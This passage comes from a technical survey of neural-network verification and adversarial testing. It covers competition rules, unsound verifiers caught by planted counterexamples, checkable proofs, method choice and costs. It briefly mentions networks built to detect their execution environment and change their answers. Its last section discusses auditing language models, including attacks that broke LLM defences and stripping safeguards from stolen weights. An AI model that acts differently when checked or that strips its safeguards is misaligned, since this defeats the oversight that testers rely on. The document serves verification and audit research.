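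A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Its result may still be wrong for a network that adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. For 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, this method gives a range containing only 1, the correct answer for real numbers, but a network that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision outputs 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* uses such differences to build networks that detect the precision or order of operations and change their answers in one particular environment. Every verifier tested gave wrong verdicts on these networks.

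One remedy for numerical error is to verify the exact implementation that will run. Another is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) considers numerical error for certificates that rely on a limit on how fast the scores can change.

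### The competition's rule for counterexamples

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that met the specification to within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two opposite answers could then both count as correct.

Suppose c = 2.00005 and the tolerance is 0.0001. The smallest margin in the square is 0.00005, so a verifier that proves robustness is right. But the point (1.00005, 0), just outside the square, has a margin of −0.00005. The tolerance enlarges the square to include this point, so the point would count as a valid counterexample.

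Since 2026, the input has to meet the specification exactly. The organisers ignore any outputs the tool submits and recompute them with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software. If the outputs violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. The table applies the rule to the running example.

| c | Submitted input | Margin | Treatment |
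|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00005 | (1.00005, 0) | −0.00005 | Invalid, since the input is outside the square |
| 2.00005 | (1, 0) | 0.00005 | Full points, but cannot overturn a proof |
| 1.99995 | (1, 0) | −0.00005 | Full points, and overturns any claimed proof |

In the second row, a tool still earns full points for reporting a violation in a robust network. The organisers accept this because software differences can make a genuine counterexample near the boundary look slightly invalid. The rule does at least stop a correct verifier from losing 150 points because of a slightly invalid counterexample. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a different version could change the verdict on extremely close cases. Using a fixed version makes the check repeatable but does not remove the rounding error.

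### Networks with known answers

Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, no tool found a counterexample to any of a set of vision-transformer properties, and Marabou reported all of them as proved. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoundnessBench* that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

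The 2026 results for the same type of network look similar. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, and α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody has refuted any of ACT's proofs. But the designers of the property set had removed most properties for which PGD could find counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

Zhou and colleagues therefore trained 26 small networks to contain hidden counterexamples. For each network, they chose a random input near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they used adversarial training to remove any other counterexamples that PGD could find. Removing new counterexamples tended to bring back old ones, so they kept training on PGD's results from the last 300 rounds.

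The researchers then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD from 1,000 starting points. These attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. The researchers also included properties without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both claimed to have proved all 10 false properties of two networks when splitting neurons. The networks used average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its average. Both verifiers relied on a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that each window starts where the previous one ends. When the windows overlapped, it gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between these two tools was weak confirmation because they shared the faulty code.

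The 2023 version of Marabou claimed to have proved 29 of 30 false properties on three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with the optimisation software Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, although they did not support the vision transformers.

The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 properties. Ladner and colleagues explain that only some of them have planted counterexamples, and several tools proved 14 of the properties without a penalty. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, received one penalty on it, and NeuralSAT received eight.

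Edoardo Manino designed SAT ReLU, a set of 100 networks translated from logic formulas. A solution to a formula corresponds to a counterexample for its network, and Manino knew in advance which formulas have solutions, so the right verdict is known for every network. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and two other tools got all 100 right in 2026.

Developers can also test a verifier's intermediate steps. ACT compares the limits it computes with the values that occur when it runs the network on sample inputs. If a tool computed an upper limit of 1.5 for a hidden unit in the running example, running the network at (1, 1) would give that unit a value of 2 and expose the error. After a test triggers a bug, the tool DelBugV can shrink the network to help developers find the cause.

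### Different faults in one error count

The 2026 competition combines incorrect results and missing counterexamples into a single count for each tool. The table shows the main-track counts. SafeNLP is a set of 1,080 properties of networks that classify sentences, and cGAN tests image-generating networks.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on many other sets |
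| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on other sets |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on image distortions, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

A tool gets a penalty for claiming to have proved a property that a valid counterexample refutes, or for reporting a violation without giving a valid counterexample. A false proof is usually more dangerous, because someone may rely on the network as a result. Ladner and colleagues mark the penalties but do not give the cause of each.

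Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. On safeNLP, Agate received 661 penalties, and other tools found counterexamples for 662 properties. Because these numbers nearly match, most of Agate's verdicts there were probably right, even though it submitted incorrect counterexamples.

SobolBox's two penalties are more likely to be for false claims of robustness, since it relies on sampling and cannot prove a property. It also earned points for nine claims of robustness on cGAN, one more than any verifier. These claims were unproved, but nobody refuted them.

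NeuralSAT's penalties are harder to interpret. It found valid counterexamples for 573 safeNLP properties, and adding the 86 penalties gives 659, again close to 662. The penalised properties are therefore probably false, but NeuralSAT may have either reported them as proved or submitted invalid counterexamples. It lost 12,900 points to these penalties, more than the 9,630 it earned on the set. The competition counts a negative total for a set as zero, and NeuralSAT still came fourth overall.

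### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record its reasoning as a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Omri Isac and colleagues added this feature to Marabou in 2022. For each case at the end of the search tree, the proof lists known inequalities and a number by which to multiply each. The multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction, which shows that the case contains no counterexample. *Farkas's lemma*, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable numbers exist whenever a linear program has no solution.

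With c = 2.5, the proof for the running example has three cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Lower limit on the margin | Inequalities to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | 1.5 − x₁/2 + x₂/2 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (x₂ ≥ −1) |
| On | Off | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) |
| On | On | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) |

In each case, adding the inequalities shows that the margin is at least 0.5. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the sums are right and that the cases cover every input. It must also check the upper line that replaces the second ReLU in the first case. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose its splits. Using exact fractions avoids rounding errors in the check, although the deployed network may still round differently.

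The size of a proof depends mainly on the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights, so a case might need roughly 1,000 multipliers, or 8 kilobytes at 8 bytes each. Checking a case takes about as many multiplications as a query. A proof with a million cases would therefore take up about 8 gigabytes and need about as much computation as a million queries. Exact fractions would make both figures larger. Isac and colleagues reported that they could almost always produce proofs for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and that doing so added little to the running time.

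Developers have to add proof production to each verifier separately, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a proof-producing verifier cannot test the soundness of most other verifiers. NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. The 2026 competition did not require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal.

Checkable proofs would reduce the need to trust a verifier's code. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It received no penalties, but this shows only that no other tool refuted its results.

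A proof can be correct but establish the wrong property if the tool parses its input incorrectly. VNN-LIB, the competition's language for stating properties, originally lacked a precisely defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsing software.

### What to report

All reports should include the network file, the exact property and the software versions. The rest depends on the result:

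- For a counterexample, give the original and changed inputs at full precision, the outputs and the hardware. Saving an image in an ordinary 8-bit format rounds its values and can undo the attack.
- For a failed attack, give the code, loss, step sizes, number of restarts and number of queries. Describe any adaptation to the defence, since masked gradients can make an attack fail.
- For a proof, give the verifier's settings, the arithmetic it used and the implementation that the proof covers. Include a checkable proof if the verifier can produce one, and list all timeouts.
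- For an estimated failure rate, give the input distribution, the sampling method, the number of samples and failures, the random seed and the confidence level.

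## Choosing and combining the methods

No single method suits every network, so an analyst has to pick several and decide which to run first. The best evidence on how whole tools compare comes from the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, whose organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 properties in 24 sets. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of them and SuperSimple, which never splits, settled 46 percent. SobolBox, which only queries the network, found 355 violations, about a third as many as either of the other two.

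SobolBox entered only 11 of the sets, so its total cannot be compared with the others. The table covers the seven sets that have results for all three tools.

| Set | Inputs that vary | Violations: α,β-CROWN | Violations: SuperSimple | Violations: SobolBox | Proofs: α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 | 139 | 54 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
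| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 59 | 14 |
| Sheared digits | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 53 |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 | 418 | 161 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 50 | 34 | 49 | 50 | 31 |
| Power grids | 22–402 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 62 | 17 |
| Total | | 780 | 749 | 312 | 798 | 330 |

### What gradients add

SuperSimple found more than twice as many violations as SobolBox in these sets, but the whole difference comes from SafeNLP. On the other six sets, SobolBox found 109 violations and SuperSimple 87. Most of those networks have only a few inputs that vary, so queries can cover the allowed region fairly well. SobolBox has a different advantage on SAT ReLU, where the counterexamples consist only of zeros and ones. SobolBox can search these values directly, while PGD moves through the values in between.

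SobolBox may have run out of time on SafeNLP, where each property had a 20-second limit. On the first ACAS Xu problems in the detailed results, it took less than half a second when it found a counterexample quickly and about 66 seconds when the property held, so it probably got little further than its first samples on SafeNLP. The gap therefore reflects SobolBox's slow optimisers as well as its lack of gradients.

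Gradients matter more for images. On five sets of classifiers with at least 784 inputs each, SuperSimple, a plain PGD attack, found 234 violations, nearly as many as the 238 found by α,β-CROWN, a much heavier tool. SobolBox was not run on these sets, but Square Attack, which relies on queries as SobolBox does, did much worse than AutoAttack on robust ImageNet networks.

PGD did badly on networks with useless or misleading gradients. One set of traffic-sign classifiers rounds values inside the network to +1 or −1, so the gradients are zero almost everywhere. α,β-CROWN found 36 violations there, two other tools found 23 between them, and SuperSimple found none. SuperSimple also found none on SoundnessBench, whose designers included counterexamples that PGD was meant to miss, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

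### What splitting adds

Splitting accounts for only part of the gap in proofs between α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple, because α,β-CROWN also has tighter bounds and a GPU.

Agate gives a better idea of what splitting can do on its own. It bounds networks with plain intervals, the crudest method, but splits the input region. It proved 85 ACAS Xu properties, compared with 54 for SuperSimple, which uses much tighter bounds but never splits. Agate had a GPU and SuperSimple did not, but bounding such a small network takes little time with or without one.

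Some networks can be verified with almost no splitting. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, α,β-CROWN proved 266 and SuperSimple proved none, but those sets had been filtered to remove properties that CROWN could prove alone. An analyst can check whether a network needs splitting by running bound propagation on a few dozen inputs before trying a slower method.

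### Attack, then bound, then split

Many tools begin with an attack, then try to prove the property with quick bounds, and split the problem into smaller ones only if both fail. NNV, for example, tests a fixed number of samples, then tries two approximate analyses of increasing precision, and finally an exact one.

This order puts the quickest verdicts first. Suppose an attack takes 1 second and bounding takes 2. SuperSimple's attack settled 30 percent of all the competition's properties and its bounds settled 16 percent. At those rates, the attack takes about 3.3 seconds per verdict and bounding takes 12.5, so the attack should go first. If only 5 percent of the properties were false, the attack would take at least 20 seconds per verdict and bounding should go first. False properties are likely to be this rare when the network has had certified training and ε is small. Splitting comes last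 either way, because its running time can double with every neuron.

Even a failed attack yields information, because the lowest margin it found shows where a proof will be hardest. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, built an early verifier, Charon, around this idea. It works as follows:

1. Run PGD over the region. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose intervals or zonotopes, and how many separate shapes to track, according to what PGD found.
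3. Try to prove the property with that choice.
4. If the proof fails, cut the region in two somewhere between its centre and PGD's lowest point, and start again on each part.

In the running example with c = 2.5, the lowest margin is 0.5, on the edge x₁ = 1, and the lines used earlier give a lower limit of −0.5. Cutting the square through its centre, at x₁ = 0, still leaves a negative limit of −0.17 in the right half. Cutting it at x₁ = 0.5, halfway from the centre to the lowest point PGD found, gives limits of 0.36 on the left and 0.1 on the right. Both are positive, so this single split proves the network robust. It works because the right-hand part is narrower, so the lines fit more tightly where the margin is small.

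Charon learns a rule for where to split the input region and how precise to make the analysis. The rule uses the distance from the region's centre to the point where PGD found the lowest margin, the margin and the network's steepness at that point, and the region's average width. Anderson and colleagues tuned the rule on just 12 ACAS Xu properties and then applied it to image classifiers.

On 585 problems, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as the verifier ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. It found 123 violations, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal none, so part of the advantage came from including an attack. On properties that hold, ReluVal solved 35 to 70 percent of those Charon solved. Anderson and colleagues credit the learned rule, but Charon and ReluVal also bound networks differently, so a version of Charon with a fixed rule would have been a better comparison.

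Charon is guaranteed to finish only if it also accepts as counterexamples points whose margin is slightly above zero. An analyst therefore has to run the network on any counterexample it reports to check that the point is really misclassified. In their taxiing study, Julian and colleagues combined the two kinds of method differently, using a verifier to choose each disturbance in a search through a simulator.

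### Using more than one verifier

The competition's ranking does not show how much the tools differ in which problems they solve. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images per network and changes of up to 0.012. Each attempt could take up to an hour. The experiments used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

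The table shows the results for ReLU networks, with 2,500 properties for digits and 2,500 for CIFAR-10.

| Verifiers | Images | Best single verifier | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five on CPUs | Digits | VeriNet, 1,799 | 1,913 | 42 |
| Five on CPUs | CIFAR-10 | Neurify, 915 | 972 | 0 |
| Three on GPUs | Digits | α,β-CROWN, 2,247 | 2,308 | 948 |
| Three on GPUs | CIFAR-10 | BaDNB, 2,332 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

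A weak verifier can still be useful if it solves properties that others don't. The CPU tool BaBSB solved only 358 digit properties, but these included 23 that no other CPU tool solved. VeriNet solved five times as many, and only 16 of those were unique to it among the CPU tools. Among the GPU tools, α,β-CROWN solved the most digit properties, but the other two together solved every property that it did.

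Some of these differences do not come from the algorithms. Neurify failed on many digit networks because it could not read their image format. König also chose the tools partly from the 2021 and 2022 competitions and ran them without tuning, which probably made them look more different than they would if experts had tuned them.

Combining two tools brought a modest gain. VeriNet and nnenum, with half an hour each, together solved 1,817 digit properties, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet with the full hour. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 CIFAR-10 properties, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. It therefore makes sense to run the strongest available verifier on every property and a second one on those left unsolved. A second verifier can also check proofs from the first, provided the two don't share faulty code.

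### A verifier written by a coding agent

Vibecheck, the runner-up that Claude Code wrote in two months, combines most of the techniques in this field: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, and branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,108 properties, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on eight years of published work. It scored 2,278.6 out of a possible 2,400, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN and 1,813.6 for third-placed PyRAT.

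Vibecheck had the best score, alone or tied, on 15 of the 24 sets. Compared with α,β-CROWN, it did worst on the traffic-sign networks, where it found 22 violations and α,β-CROWN found 36. On TinyImageNet, it found one more violation than α,β-CROWN.

This result suggests that building a strong verifier no longer takes a specialist team many years, at least when the techniques are published and test problems are available. An analyst with an unusual network could have an agent adapt a verifier to it. The resulting proofs would need to be checked independently, since it might be that no one has read the verifier's code closely.

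### A decision procedure

The choice of method depends on five things, and the order in which to settle them matters:

1. **The claim.** Decide whether the analysis has to find a failure, rule failures out or show that they are rare.
2. **Access.** Get the weights if possible, even when the worry is an outsider who can only send queries. A gradient attack gives a stricter test for the same effort.
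3. **One input or a sequence.** If outputs affect later inputs, use a simulator and find out whether it can restart from a stored state.
4. **The number of inputs that vary.** With up to about ten, search the region by queries and let the verifier split inputs. With hundreds or more, use gradients and split neurons.
5. **The size of the network.** Bound a few dozen inputs. If most limits are just below zero, splitting may finish the proofs. If they are far below zero or the verifier runs out of memory, a proof for this network is unlikely.

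The boundary of ten inputs is a rough guide, based on how well SobolBox and the input-splitting verifiers perform on small problems. The table lists which methods to try for each claim.

| Claim required | With the weights | With queries only |
|---|---|---|
| The network can fail | PGD with several starts, then AutoAttack, then branch and bound | Transfer attacks, then Square Attack, or HopSkipJump if only labels are available |
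| It never fails in the region | Bound propagation, then splitting | Randomised smoothing, which covers only the smoothed classifier |
| It rarely fails | Importance sampling guided by gradients | Random sampling or multilevel splitting |
| A controller can fail during a run | Simulator search, with gradients or a verifier choosing disturbances | Optimisation, tree search or reinforcement learning in a simulator |
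| A controller never fails during a run | Reachable sets, for small controllers | None of these methods |

If a proof is necessary but out of reach, the remaining option is to replace the network with one that has had certified training.

### Counting the cost

Published comparisons often leave out some of the computation required, most commonly for training. The table shows the largest number of queries needed to test 1,000 small colour images. Each PGD step counts as three queries because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

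| Method | Queries before the first image | Queries per image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, five starts of 100 steps | 0 | 1,500 | 1.5 million |
| Square Attack | 0 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Trained agent (Domico and colleagues, 2025 version) | 5 million | 1,000 | 6 million |
| Randomised smoothing | 0 | 100,100 | 100 million |

PGD and Square Attack need about the same amount of computation here, so when both are possible, the analyst should compare how many counterexamples each finds. Training accounts for five sixths of the agent's total computation. Smoothing needs by far the most, even without counting the training on noisy images, but it is the only one of the four methods that gives a guarantee.

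Learned verifiers also take processor time to train. Each time Anderson and colleagues tried a new version of Charon's rule, they ran it on the 12 training problems for up to 700 seconds each, so one trial could use 8,400 seconds of processor time. The later running times do not include this training.

Hardware makes comparisons harder still. König points out that a GPU verifier generally uses the whole card for one property, while a machine with many CPU cores can work on many properties at once. If a CPU verifier needs 30 seconds per property on one core, a 64-core machine can settle 64 properties in that time, while a GPU verifier that takes 1 second per property would settle 30. The competition avoids part of this problem by offering machines of equal cost, but it gives each tool only one property at a time. For an analyst with thousands of properties, the price per verdict is a better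 measure than the time a single verdict takes.

### Three cases

Suppose a manufacturer supplies the weights of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and wants proof that they meet all 186 properties. The budget is six hours on one rented GPU machine, which allows 116 seconds per property. The networks are small, so a complete verifier is the obvious choice. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT all settled every property within this limit. On the first problems in the results, α,β-CROWN typically took less than half a second to find a violation and about 2 seconds to prove a property.

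That leaves plenty of time to repeat the analysis with PyRAT, which accounts for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU. The result would be 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The proofs concern single decisions by the network, so showing that two aircraft never collide would require a further analysis of their movements.

If the manufacturer refused to release the weights, an analyst could still find most of the violations by querying the network. SobolBox found 42 of the 47 this way, but its 115 reports that a property holds would not count as proofs.

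Suppose an image classifier is behind an interface that lets the analyst send images and read the scores, at 20 milliseconds per query. The budget is a million queries for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which takes about 5.6 hours. The analyst first tries two adversarial examples on each image, one from an ordinary surrogate and one from a robustly trained surrogate, using 2,000 queries in total. Square Attack then gets just under 1,000 queries for each remaining image.

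An ordinary network would fail on almost every input, and the test would take about 40 minutes at the average of 112 queries reported earlier. Testing a robust network would use most of the budget, because every failed attack runs to its limit. If the interface returned only labels, HopSkipJump would probably find fewer counterexamples with the same budget.

The report can state how many images have a counterexample, but not that the others are safe. Randomised smoothing would add little, because a million queries would cover only nine images. Training an agent would take five times the entire budget. Asking the provider for the weights would be the most useful next step.

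**A driving policy in a simulator.** Suppose one run takes 30 seconds and the analyst has ten copies of the simulator for a day, enough for 28,800 runs. The analyst writes the safety requirement as a score, then does ten separate searches of up to 1,500 runs each, the limit in the ARCH falsification category. These searches use at least two kinds of optimiser or learning method. Tree search is also worth trying if the simulator can restart from a stored state.

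The searches use at most 15,000 runs, which leaves 13,800 for random sampling from a realistic distribution of traffic and weather. If none of those fails, the failure rate is below about 2 in 10,000 runs with 95 percent confidence. A search may still find a failure without contradicting this bound, because it targets rare events. Both results depend on how realistic the simulator is.

Training an attacker that needed a million runs would take 35 days on the same machines, so the analyst would need a faster simulator for most of those runs. A proof is unrealistic unless the policy is about as small as the controllers in the ARCH verification category.

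### How much access auditors should have

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) adapted gradient, search, reinforcement-learning and human attacks to defences for large language models. The attacks broke most of the defences previously reported to be almost completely resistant. The developers of many large language models keep the weights secret, so an outside auditor's choice of attack depends on what the developer permits.

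Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries learns about only the behaviour those queries happen to trigger, and gets little help in finding its cause. Access to gradients and activations makes the search for failures more efficient. Fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues also call for access to documents, such as descriptions of the training data and the results of internal tests, to help auditors decide where to look.

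Evidence from image classifiers supports using gradients. On robust networks, an audit based on query attacks would have missed more than half of the counterexamples that AutoAttack found. The case for gradients is weaker for language models because text changes in discrete steps. OpenAI's GPT-Red works mainly through queries and still finds many failures. Access to fine-tuning and documents may therefore add more to an audit of a language model than access to gradients.

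Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors full access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a leak can't be undone. Someone who stole them could also train away the model's safeguards. Internal documents may contain trade secrets, and training data may contain personal information. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can use a model's internals without receiving a copy. A developer could offer an interface that returns gradients and activations, let auditors run their own code on its computers, or admit them to a secure site under a confidentiality agreement. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it, and the developer still controls what auditors can examine.

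Outside testers of closed models have worked mostly through queries, though developers have sometimes given them further access or information. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI had let it read GPT-5's reasoning text and had answered questions about the model's training. Anthropic said the same year that it had given US and British government testers versions of its systems without safeguards, along with details of how the safeguards worked. Any auditor can download a model with published weights and compute its gradients, though the training data and internal test results may still be secret.
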